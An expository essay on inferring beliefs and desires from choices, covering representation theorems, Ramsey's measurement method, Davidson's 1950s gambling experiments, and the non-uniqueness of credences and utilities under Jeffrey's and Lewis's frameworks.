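# Interpreting preferences and beliefs from choices without assuming rationality

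## Preferences, beliefs and two meanings of rationality

Interpreting an agent's choices means inferring from them what it wants and believes. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything capable of deliberating and acting. Economists draw such inferences from purchases, and psychologists draw them from choices between gambles. Both use decision theory, which mathematically relates an agent's preferences to how probable it thinks various events are and how much it wants various outcomes. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes three uses of the theory. The normative use concerns how people ought to choose, the descriptive use concerns how they do choose, and the interpretive use infers an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, points out that nobody has direct access to another agent's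 mental states, so an assumption of rationality has to link them to behaviour. This makes it unclear whether the same method could ever show that the agent is irrational.

### One choice and several explanations

A woman leaves home with an umbrella. Suppose that she loses 1 by carrying it and *w* by getting wet, in whatever unit measures what matters to her, and that the umbrella would keep her completely dry. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to rain. If she takes the umbrella, she loses 1 whatever the weather, while if she leaves it behind, she loses *w* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average loss of *p* × *w*. Someone who wants the smallest average loss therefore takes the umbrella when *p* × *w* exceeds 1.

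A neighbour who sees her go by, and who assumes that she chooses in this way, can conclude only that *p* × *w* is above 1. She may think rain is as likely as not and mind it moderately, so that *p* is 0.5 and *w* is 3. Or she may think rain is very unlikely but be wearing a suede coat that water would ruin, so that *p* is 0.05 and *w* is 30. In both cases the product is 1.5, so she takes the umbrella. But she may instead put the chance of rain at 1 in 100, mind it moderately, and take the umbrella because she takes it every day. The product is then 0.03, and the neighbour's assumption gives him a false view of her beliefs or her desires, an error he could not detect from this one act.

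The neighbour can learn more by watching her on more mornings. Suppose she takes the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, and leaves it whenever the chance is 30% or less. Then 0.4 × *w* is above 1 and 0.3 × *w* is below 1, so *w* lies between 2.5 and about 3.3. The neighbour has now measured how much she minds getting wet, but only by assuming that she believes the forecast, that *w* stays the same from day to day, and that she decides according to the formula.

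### The terms and the axioms

The example already contains most of the vocabulary. The last three rows of the table are axioms, which are conditions that a theory of rational choice places on preferences.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A ranking of one option over another | She would rather carry the umbrella than risk a soaking. |
| Credence | A degree of belief, represented by a number from 0 to 1 | Her credence in rain is 0.5. |
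| Utility | A number that represents how strongly an agent wants an outcome | Dry without an umbrella is 0, dry with one is −1, wet is −3. |
| Expected utility | The sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability | Leaving the umbrella at home: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. |
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Between tea and coffee she prefers tea, prefers coffee or does not mind. |
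| Transitivity | Whoever prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c* | Whoever prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries prefers cherries to strawberries. |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two options does not change which of them the agent prefers | Whoever prefers tea to coffee prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water. |

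The term "preference" causes the most trouble because it has two meanings. Economists in the revealed preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, treat a preference as a pattern of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. If preference is choice, the completeness axiom holds automatically, since someone who has to choose will choose something. It can fail if preference is a judgement, because an agent may have no view on some pairs of options. The encyclopedia's example is whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

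The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives a further reason to distinguish preference from choice. An agent who prefers *x* to *y* may still pick *y* because she is wrong about which options are in front of her. For example, a shopper who likes sweet apples takes the sour ones if someone has switched the labels. An observer can infer her preference from her choice only if they also know what she believed.

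The usual defence of transitivity is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*. Starting with *a*, he will swap it for *b*, swap *b* for *c*, and then pay a small sum to swap *c* for *a*. Each trade suits his preferences at the time, but he ends up with what he started with, less the money, and the same trades can then be repeated.

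Independence is harder to defend, because many people violate it without seeming foolish. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the others, and many of the same people choose the gamble on $2,500. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either. Independence requires an agent to ignore what the two options have in common, so anyone who takes the certain sum in the first choice ought to choose the gamble on $2,400 in the second.

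### What a representation theorem proves

Axioms matter to interpretation because of representation theorems, which prove that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function, often with some set of credences. The simplest case involves no probabilities. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates it with an agent who writes all her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness ensures that every option has a line, and transitivity ensures that no option needs two. If she numbers the lines from the bottom up, the numbers are a utility function. They record only the order of her preferences, so utility in this sense is not a quantity of pleasure that she is trying to collect.

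Measuring how far apart the options are requires gambles. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4; if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but on either scale Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

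John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this into a theorem in 1944. They added continuity to completeness, transitivity and independence. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome be so bad that an agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for some improvement. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms exactly when she ranks the lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. The probabilities in these lotteries are given, an assumption Leonard Savage dropped in 1954. His agent ranks acts whose results depend on the state of the world. If her preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a utility function and a single set of credences, relative to which she maximises expected utility.

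Savage's result means that a sufficiently full record of preferences would distinguish the two women in the umbrella example, whom the neighbour could not tell apart. If each could stake a prize on either rain or drawing a red ball from an urn in which a fifth of the balls are red, the woman with a credence of 0.5 in rain would bet on rain, and the woman with a credence of 0.05 would bet on the urn. However, Savage needs a ranking of every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and some of these are not acts that anyone could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the "act" that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

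The theorems provide a way to measure the degrees of belief and utilities of agents who satisfy the axioms. They give no reason to think that any actual agent does, and Allais's case suggests that many do not. They also do not settle whether the numbers stand for anything in the agent's mind. Buchak reports a standing disagreement between those who think that preferences define an agent's utilities and those who think that preferences only help an observer to discover them. Zynda (2022), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the framework of expected utility from the start. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) deny that the theorems can justify the rule that people should have probabilistic degrees of belief and maximise expected utility.

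### Three claims about rationality

The neighbour assumed that the woman was rational, and the theorems assume that preferences satisfy axioms. Whether either assumption could turn out false depends on which of three claims we mean.

In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) held that only largely rational agents have beliefs and desires. On his view, a state counts as a belief partly because of how it fits with the agent's other beliefs, its desires and the world, so a creature whose states fitted together in no sensible way would have no beliefs. Rationality of this kind is a priori, because the conditions for attributing beliefs and desires guarantee it, and no experiment could find a believer who lacked it.

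Empirical rationality means conforming to a stated standard that the observed choices could have violated. Whether a particular person satisfies independence over Allais's lotteries is therefore a question of fact. Nobody knows before she chooses whether she will take the safer option twice or switch.

A more sweeping claim is that any pattern of choice can count as rational, because an interpreter can always redescribe the options more finely until the apparent violation disappears. For example, the man whose preferences ran in a circle would no longer have circular preferences if "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" were treated as different options.

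A priori and empirical rationality can look incompatible. Buchak describes this problem for interpreters such as the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 treated the principle that rational agents maximise expected utility as close to true by definition. If only agents who maximise expected utility are intelligible, and human beings are intelligible, then human beings maximise expected utility. Yet they appear not to, and there would be little point in recommending the theory to them if they could not fail to follow it.

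The difficulty comes from applying the requirement to every choice. Davidson requires only that beliefs and desires meet "at least rough standards of consistency and correctness", and that they do so "to an adequate degree". This concerns most of an agent's attitudes and leaves open whether she satisfies a particular axiom on a particular occasion. In Buchak's umbrella example, someone generally takes her umbrella when the reported chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when she is almost certain of rain. In the terms used above, taking it at a credence of 0.5 requires *w* to be above 2, while leaving it at a credence of 0.95 requires *w* to be below about 1.05, so no fixed *w* fits both choices. If there are fifty mornings of the usual kind and one exception, the natural conclusion is that *w* is above 2 and that she made a mistake on the exceptional morning.

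Her choices over the fifty mornings fix the value of *w*, and the exceptional morning counts as a lapse only relative to that value. Had she taken the umbrella at random, nobody could have inferred how much she minded the rain, or therefore which mornings were mistakes. A single axiom can still be tested when her choices are largely coherent, because those choices provide the baseline for the test.

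This reconciliation leaves "an adequate degree" imprecise, so it is unclear how many lapses an agent could commit before an interpreter should doubt the attributions themselves. It also fails for anyone who thinks a particular axiom allows no exceptions. John Broome, for instance, holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. His view concerns betterness and rational preference, but someone who extended it to all preferences, rational or not, could never report finding an intransitive preference.

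### Why a theory needs choices that it cannot fit

Unrestricted redescription is a much more serious threat to empirical rationality. Suppose the neighbour refuses to admit that the woman ever slips. He can explain the odd morning by supposing that getting wet mattered less to her that day, and set *w* at 1 for that day only. Sometimes this would be correct. She might have been wearing an old raincoat, for example, which he could check. But if he may reset *w* every morning with no evidence except the choice he wants to explain, he can fit any sequence of choices and cannot predict what she will do tomorrow. With *w* fixed between 2.5 and 3.3, he expects her to take the umbrella at a forecast of 80% and leave it at 10%, and her choice on either morning could prove him wrong. Buchak accordingly calls the interpretations that result from treating expected utility as inviolable "uninformative".

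An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two replies to the charge that the theory is empty. The first is that some descriptions of the options are better than others, because they are simpler or because they distinguish only outcomes that an agent could reasonably care to distinguish, and that some agents will violate the theory under these better descriptions. The second accepts that nobody can violate the theory, and treats expected utility as a way of organising choices so that beliefs and desires can be measured. This second reply concedes less than it seems to, but it still faces the problem of the neighbour. A thermometer would not measure temperature if one could redraw its scale after each reading. Similarly, measuring *w* on Monday is useful only if the result rules out some of what the woman might do on Tuesday.

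Davidson separated the formal theory of choice from its empirical interpretation. The theory describes an abstract structure, and whether an actual agent has that structure depends on what one counts as evidence of a preference. For example, the axioms alone do not determine whether $0 after turning down a certain $2,400 is the same outcome as $0 after turning down a long shot. Allais's choosers violate independence if the two outcomes are the same, but may satisfy it if they are different. An experimenter who wants to learn from the choices whether people satisfy independence therefore has to decide whether the outcomes are the same before the choices are made.

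## Ramsey's method and Davidson's experiments

An experimenter who has settled which outcomes count as the same still faces the neighbour's problem with the umbrella. A choice depends on credences and utilities together, so he needs the credences to calculate the utilities and the utilities to calculate the credences. In an early experiment on measuring utility, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, avoided this problem by assuming that people's credences matched the true odds. They offered people bets in which they could lose 5 cents or win an amount that varied. Suppose someone is just willing to accept an even chance of losing 5 cents or winning 10. On Mosteller and Nogee's assumption, he likes winning 10 cents as much as he dislikes losing 5. But if we assume instead that he values money in proportion to its amount, his credence in winning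 is only 1/3.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, saw no more reason to accept one assumption than the other. They used a method that requires neither, which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had outlined in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability".

### Recovering credences and utilities together

Ramsey begins by looking for an event to which the agent must give a credence of one half. Offer her two gambles. One pays $10 if an event E happens and nothing otherwise, and the other pays nothing if E happens and $10 otherwise. If she thought E more likely than not she would choose the first, and if she thought it less likely she would choose the second. Suppose she is indifferent. Writing *p* for her credence in E and *u* for utility, we have

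*p* × *u*($10) + (1 − *p*) × *u*($0) = *p* × *u*($0) + (1 − *p*) × *u*($10).

As long as she prefers $10 to nothing, this holds only if *p* is 1/2.

The equation already assumes that she ranks gambles by their expected utility. It also assumes that her credences in E and not-E add up to 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists among Ramsey's presuppositions. Finally, it assumes that $10 is worth the same to her whether or not E happens. That would fail if the prize were an umbrella and E were rain. Ramsey therefore required E to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent does not care for its own sake whether E happens.

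The second step uses E to space the utilities. We set *u*($0) at 0 and *u*($10) at 1, which only fixes the zero and the unit. We then vary a guaranteed sum until she finds it exactly as good as $10 on E and nothing otherwise. If that sum is $4, then *u*($4) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If she also finds a guaranteed $1.50 as good as $4 on E and nothing otherwise, *u*($1.50) is 0.25. We again assume that she maximises expected utility, and also that her utilities stay the same from one question to the next and that $4 is worth as much to her as a prize in a gamble as it is when guaranteed. Her preferences among these sums must also be transitive, because no numbers could represent them if they were cyclic.

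The third step uses these utilities to measure her credence in any other event F, such as a particular horse winning a race. If she is indifferent between $1.50 and a bet that pays $10 if F happens and nothing otherwise, her credence in F must be 0.25, because $1.50 has a utility of 0.25 and $10 has a utility of 1. (An observer who treated dollars as utilities would get 0.15.) This step assumes that her credence in F does not depend on the prize. A gambler who becomes more confident in a horse when he stands to win a lot on it would not have a single credence to measure.

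So far we have only used her answers to assign the numbers. To test whether she has the utilities they describe, we need to ask a question whose answer they already imply. Suppose she finds $7 exactly as good as $10 on E and $4 otherwise, so that *u*($7) is 0.75. A gamble that pays $7 on E and $1.50 otherwise then has an expected utility of 0.5, and she should find it exactly as good as $4 for certain. If she would rather have the $4, no set of utilities fits all her answers. Davidson and colleagues criticised Mosteller and Nogee for not systematically checking for such failures.

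### The die with nonsense syllables

Davidson had moved to Stanford in 1951. According to Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*, he arrived with no philosophical project of his own and began working on decision theory with Patrick Suppes and J.J.C. McKinsey. He, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel finished their experiments in the first half of 1954, described them in the 1955 monograph and published them in the 1957 book *Decision Making*.

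Their subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for odd jobs at $1 an hour and expected to spend two hours stapling. On arrival, each learned that he could take part in an experiment instead if he gambled with his $2 of wages. Only one person declined, though anyone who lost all his money early would have to staple for the remaining time without pay.

A suitable E was hard to find. The experimenters tried heads against tails, odd against even numbers on a die, and two coins matching against not matching, but each time most people preferred to bet on one side. They might have thought that side more likely or just liked betting on it, and swapping the prizes could not distinguish between these explanations. The experimenters eventually had a die made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because these syllables have almost no associations. They made two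 more dice with other syllables and changed dice after each throw, since most subjects thought a syllable less likely after it had come up several times in a row.

With these dice, an extra cent was enough to determine which bet subjects chose. For example, a bet on ZOJ could win 5 cents or lose 5, while a bet on ZEJ could win 6 or lose 5. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in each should bet on ZEJ, and should switch when the extra cent moves to ZOJ. All nineteen subjects met this condition, although the experimenters treated a few confused answers at the start as practice.

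To measure utilities, they gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1, and then looked for the amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. Subjects had to choose one of two gambles and could not say that they were indifferent, so the experimenter varied one amount until the subject's choice changed. In an example from the monograph, the first gamble is to win 12 cents or lose an amount that varies, and the second is to win 6 cents or lose 11. The subject takes the first gamble when the varying loss is 16 or 17 cents and the second when it is 18 or 20, so his point of indifference lies between 17 and 18 cents.

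The experimenters then used different gambles to find some of the same amounts again. For example, they had first found the loss with a utility of −3 by comparing a certain loss of 4 cents with an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing the unknown amount. Later they measured it again using a choice between two gambles, which relied on the amount they had since found for a utility of −5. A subject failed if the two answers differed by more than the margin of error. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed this check and three others like it.

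For about a third of the subjects, however, the first check initially failed. The experimenters supposed that a liking for gambling had distorted the comparison with a certain loss, so they changed the original amount by a cent and tried again. This was a reasonable correction, but it means that for these subjects the first check helped to set the scale as well as test it, and only the other three checks were full tests. The experimenters also left out the remaining predictions that involved a certain outcome. In Allais's cases, people depart from expected utility when one option is certain, so the fifteen successes are no evidence that people satisfy independence in such cases.

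The successes still showed more than a preference for gambles that pay more on average. One subject's utilities implied that he would prefer an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning 18 to an even chance of winning 6 or 11. He chose the first gamble, as predicted, although it is worth 7 cents on average and the second is worth 8.5. Twelve of the fifteen subjects had utilities that were not proportional to money.

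The experimenters tried Ramsey's third step on only seven of these fifteen. They used a die with two rounded ends, which could land on any of four faces, and measured each subject's credence in one face with three different sets of prizes. For one subject the three ranges were 0.20 to 0.24, 0.21 to 0.26 and 0.15 to 0.24, which all allow a credence between 0.21 and 0.24. For another they were 0.41 to 1, 0.28 to 0.67 and 0.16 to 0.35, which no single credence fits. Five of the seven had ranges that overlapped, and four of those five had a credence below the true probability of 1/4. Davidson and colleagues regarded this part as an illustration of the method and attached little importance to the results.

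### What would have refuted the model

Davidson and his colleagues treated each subject as a separate experiment and made no claim that most people fit the theory. When a subject failed a check, they concluded that the subject's choices as a whole did not fit together. They did not attribute the failure to the answer that revealed it, because they saw no reason to trust the earlier choices more than the later ones. Of the four subjects who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay. The other two were very tense, asked for advice and commented on how unsystematic they were.

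According to the 1957 book, when a prediction is false, the theorist must reject "the conjunction of formal model and empirical interpretation" (quoted in Lee 2010, *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*). The theorist may then revise the model, the interpretation or both. Under this rule, the experimental results could count against expected utility theory as a description of people, but no single result would force the theorist to give it up. The theorist could instead conclude, for example, that a forced choice between two gambles is poor evidence of preference.

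Their interpretation relied on an especially vulnerable assumption. The theory is about preferences, which the experimenter can observe only through choices, so he has to assume that a person offered the same options again will choose the same way. Within a two-hour session the subjects almost always did. Eight came back after a few days or weeks, two of them twice, and in 42 of 48 comparisons the new range for an amount overlapped with the old one. But the experimenters took precautions to get this stability. They postponed the payouts until a subject had made all his choices about utilities, because winning and losing had changed what people chose in pilot studies. People are less consistent without such precautions, and *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) started from the observation that a person does not always repeat a choice even when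 nothing relevant seems to have changed.

### The sessions with Carlsmith

Davidson ran a further experiment with Merrill Carlsmith in which people made choices over six sessions, without rewards or feedback. In passages quoted by Lee, Davidson's 1974 essay "Psychology as Philosophy" reports that their preferences at first contained intransitivities, which gradually disappeared. By the end of the sixth session, every subject was almost perfectly consistent. Davidson also pooled each person's choices over all the trials, counting the option chosen more often from a pair as the one the person really preferred, and found almost no inconsistencies left.

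Davidson concluded that a static theory like Ramsey's cannot predict choices accurately even under the most careful control, because merely making choices changes later ones. He also concluded that people apparently had consistent values from the start and expressed them better as they went on. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

Pooling repeated choices reduces inconsistencies that come from occasional slips and exposes those that come from circular preferences. Suppose a woman prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *a* to *c*, and each of her choices has an independent 1 in 5 chance of going against her preference. If she chooses once from each pair, her choices run in a circle 16% of the time. If she chooses five times from each pair and we count the majority, the figure falls to about 5%. For someone who chooses at random, it is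 25% with or without pooling. For someone who has circular preferences and slips at the same rate as the woman, pooling raises it from 52% to about 84%. Davidson's result is therefore evidence that his subjects' intransitivities were mostly slips. Later statistical tests of consistency also rely on this difference between slips and circular preferences.

The consistency of the pooled choices is weaker evidence that subjects had consistent values from the start. If a subject's choices had settled by the third session, four of the six sessions would agree and would determine every majority choice, whatever the subject chose in the first two. The pooled record would then look consistent even if the subject had formed those preferences while choosing. Davidson's first conclusion, that choosing changes later choices, makes this a serious possibility. To distinguish the two explanations, one could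 pool only the early sessions and check whether they already agree with the final choices.

### From a simplifying assumption to a necessary one

Lee argues that Davidson changed his mind about what the rationality assumptions were for. She compares their early role to Galilean idealisation, the deliberate simplification of a phenomenon in order to study it, as when Newton treated the sun as stationary. On her account, Davidson and Suppes assumed transitivity and stable utilities in the 1950s because this ruled out countless rival explanations of the same choices and made the calculations possible. They knew the assumptions might be false and expected to revise them if they were.

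Davidson's results with Carlsmith could have led him to revise the model's assumptions. Lee points out that the results undermined the model's predictions but did little damage to transitivity, which held up rather well over the longer run. Davidson could have kept the model as an idealisation that leaves out how preferences develop. Instead, she says, he came to treat consistency as a condition of having preferences at all, and later used this to argue that only largely rational creatures have beliefs. He also reinterpreted the experiment, now writing that it was significant because it showed "how easy it is to interpret choice behavior" as consistent and rational. He had earlier concluded that the subjects had consistent values, whereas this new conclusion is about the interpreter, who can dismiss an inconsistent choice as a failure of perception or execution.

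Lee thinks this was the wrong lesson and that later psychology shows why. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants the odds and assumed that participants believed them, which removed the need to infer credences from choices. They found that people reverse their preferences when the same gamble is worded differently, which contradicts the early model. This method brings back the assumption about credences that Davidson and his colleagues had refused to make. Still, mistaken credences alone would not explain such a reversal, unless the wording changed what people believed about the odds.

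Lee's reading fits the statements about refutation in the 1957 book, but it makes the early and late views look further apart than they were. The 1955 monograph already warned that it is hard to know how to test whether a man's preferences have any particular structure unless they stay the same for long enough. It also held that there was no serious evidence that a subject had a utility function until he had passed the checks, and it did not describe the four students who failed as having irrational utilities. This is close to Davidson's later claim that we can make good sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes.

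However, the experiments did not require Davidson to extend this from utilities to beliefs and desires in general. More than two decades after working with Davidson, Suppes wrote in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that the two of them disagreed about psychology as a science, and about science in general. A failed check shows that no utility scale fits a student's choices between gambles for a few cents. The two tense students failed the check, but they plainly had desires and beliefs, since they wanted advice and thought they were choosing without a system.

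## Why a rational agent's choices still fit many beliefs and desires

More than one set of credences and utilities would have fitted equally well the choices of the students who passed Davidson's checks. The same is true even for an agent who never makes a mistake and whose every choice, actual or hypothetical, we know.

### When a prize is worth more in the rain

Suppose again that the woman with the umbrella has a credence of 0.5 in rain, loses 1 by carrying the umbrella and loses 3 by getting wet. A second woman has a credence of only 0.05 in rain, but when it rains, everything matters ten times as much to her as to the first woman, so she loses 10 by carrying the umbrella and 30 by getting wet. When it is dry, everything matters about half as much to her as to the first woman, and she loses 0.53 by carrying the umbrella. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.53, or 1, if she takes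 the umbrella, and 0.05 × 30, or 1.5, if she leaves it. The first woman's expected losses are also 1 and 1.5.

Offering each woman the same prize for a correct bet on either rain or a red ball, drawn from an urn in which a fifth of the balls are red, no longer tells them apart, because both bet on rain. The first woman gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the prize has a utility of 1 for her whether or not it rains, so a bet on rain is worth 0.5 to her and a bet on the urn 0.2. The second woman gives rain a probability of only 0.05, but the prize has a utility of 10 for her if it rains and 0.53 if it doesn't. A bet on rain is therefore worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to her, and a bet on the urn is worth a fifth of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.2.

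Any rational agent's choices depend on her credence in each state of the world multiplied by the utility of the outcome in that state, so we can change her credences without changing her choices if we adjust her utilities to compensate. Let *P*(*s*) be her credence in state *s* and *u*(*x*) the utility of outcome *x*. If we replace *P*(*s*) with any other positive credence *Q*(*s*), and replace *u*(*x*) in that state with *u*(*x*) × *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*), the product stays the same, so every act keeps its expected utility. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that we could even represent any such agent as thinking all states equally likely.

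The second woman is odd, but it is normal for utilities to depend on the state of the world. Bradley would rather have £100 than a case of wine, but not if inflation were high. A life insurance payout is worth a different amount to the policyholder depending on whether they are alive or dead.

Savage's axioms appear to exclude this. He required that someone who prefers one outcome to another prefer it in every state of the world. To rank outcomes apart from states, he assumed that each outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. He then counted an agent as thinking rain more likely than drawing a red ball if she would rather win a prize if it rains than if a red ball is drawn, and required her to have the same preference for any other prize. His theorem gives a single set of credences, paired with a utility function that is the same in every state.

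However, the agent's choices do not show that her utilities are the same in every state. The two women have the same preferences, so if the first satisfies Savage's axioms, the second does too. The axioms require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but allow the differences in utility between them to vary. Bradley therefore calls the choice of state-independent utilities "entirely arbitrary". We can infer a credence of 0.5 from the woman's bets only if we assume that the prize is worth as much to her in rain as in dry weather, as Ramsey assumed about his $10.

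Savage's reliance on constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state, is a further problem. If we remove the dependence on inflation by describing an outcome as "£100 while prices are stable", Savage needs an act that produces this outcome even in a state where prices are soaring. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that an outcome is ultimately an experience, and that the impossible acts serve "something like construction lines in geometry". Bradley rejects the first reply because the value of an experience also depends on the state of the world. For example, he prefers amusement to sadness, but not if a close friend has died. The second reply doesn't help an interpreter, who cannot offer anyone an impossible act.

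Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021), Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. If an agent gives some credence to a meteorite soon killing everyone, she must rank an act that leads to the same outcome whether that happens or humanity survives another 200,000 years.

### How belief can reverse while preference stays the same

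The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by giving up the division into states, acts and outcomes. In his 1965 theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, each weighted by how likely it is if the proposition is true. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1966. Lewis and Davidson both relied on it to explain radical interpretation, which means working out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings from evidence that presupposes none of them. Davidson had by then rejected Ramsey's method for this purpose because the agent has to understand the words the experimenter uses to describe the gambles.

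Bolker's theorem does not determine a single set of credences. Give a tautology, which is never news, a utility of 0. If *P* and *U* represent an agent's preferences, so do

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (*cU*(*X*) + 1) and *U*′(*X*) = *aU*(*X*) / (*cU*(*X*) + 1),

where *a* is any positive number and *c* is any number that keeps *cU*(*X*) + 1 above zero for every proposition. Changing *a* only changes the unit of utility. A positive *c* raises the agent's credence in what she wants and lowers it in what she does not want.

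Because *U* is an average, *P*(*X*) × *U*(*X*) adds up over mutually exclusive propositions. *P*′ is *P* plus *c* times this product, so it adds up too, and it still gives the tautology a credence of 1. Multiplying the two formulas gives *P*′(*X*) × *U*′(*X*) = *a* × *P*(*X*) × *U*(*X*), so *U*′ is the required kind of average relative to *P*′. *U*′ is higher whenever *U* is higher, so the ranking of propositions does not change.

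Suppose a woman has applied for a job. Let *X* be that she gets it, with credence 0.40 and utility 1, and let *Y* be that her train leaves from an even-numbered platform, with credence 0.45 and utility 0. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, we get the following.

| Proposition | *P* | *U* | *P*′ | *U*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job (*X*) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| She does not get the job | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.40 | −1 |
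| The platform is even-numbered (*Y*) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

On the first interpretation, she thinks the even platform is more likely than the job, and on the second she thinks the reverse. On both, she would most like to hear that she has the job and least like to hear that she does not. The utilities differ because they are measured from the tautology, which tells her nothing new and is set at zero. If she already expects the job, she gains less from hearing that she has it and loses more from hearing that she does not.

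We can't find out by offering her bets either, because "she bets $10 on the job" is itself a proposition, with the same place in her ranking under both interpretations. Suppose she would rather bet the $10 on the platform. On the first interpretation, this is because she thinks the platform is likelier, and on the second, it is because the money is worth less to her if she has the job.

Her utilities limit which values of *c* are allowed. For example, *c* can be 0.5 only if every proposition has a utility above −2. If her utilities had no upper or lower limit, only *c* = 0 would be allowed and her credences would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's utilities are unlimited in both directions, and find it even less plausible that having beliefs should require such utilities.

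They also claim that the order of belief can be reversed for almost any two propositions that are neither neutral nor close to certainly false, which is more than the formulas support. Their example is a woman who may think a successful career with snow in Copenhagen is more likely than a successful career with snow in London. Rescaling can reverse that order only if she values the two propositions differently. If she does not care where it snows, they have the same utility, so rescaling multiplies both credences by the same factor and keeps their order.

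When the order does reverse, the two interpretations differ in substance. Davidson compared the remaining freedom in interpretation to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, but that choice never changes which of two days was hotter. In the example, the woman's credence in getting the job is also below one half on one interpretation and above it on the other. If believing something takes a credence of more than about a half, she believes that she will get the job only on the second. This matters for Davidson because he used preferences to discover which sentences a speaker holds true, and only then worked out what those sentences mean.

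### Lewis's perverse interpretations

Jeffrey's rescaling changes credences in a regular way, but Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that much stranger interpretations also fit an agent's choices. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that people usually support such claims only by vaguely suggesting that odd desires could compensate for odd beliefs, whereas Lewis offered what looks like a proof. Elliott (2021) sets out Lewis's argument in full in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*.

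Suppose Karl always maximises expected utility and his basic values never change. When he learns something, he drops the possibilities it excludes and keeps his credences in the others in the same proportions. We can sort possible worlds into cells, with two worlds in the same cell if Karl perceives and does exactly the same things in both. Suppose one cell contains three worlds. In each, he gives money to famine relief abroad and receives a letter of thanks, and the worlds differ only in how many people the money feeds. With Elliott's numbers, two interpretations of Karl might be as follows.

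| World | Ordinary credence | Ordinary value | Perverse credence | Perverse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money feeds a few people | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It feeds more people | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It feeds a great many people | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The ordinary Karl thinks his money will probably do a lot of good and hopes it does. The perverse Karl is certain his money will not feed a great many people, would be sorry if it did, and does not mind whether it feeds a few or somewhat more. Yet both give the cell a credence of 0.6 and an average value of 7. The ordinary Karl's average is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6, and the perverse Karl's is 7 because both worlds he considers possible have that value.

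Karl's perceptions exclude whole cells, and his options differ only in which cells remain. Nothing he perceives or does can therefore distinguish worlds within a cell, so the two interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever he experiences. A perverse interpretation can also be quite general. The philosopher Robert Williams describes "bubble" interpretations, on which an agent gives very little credence to anything beyond his immediate surroundings and does not care what happens there.

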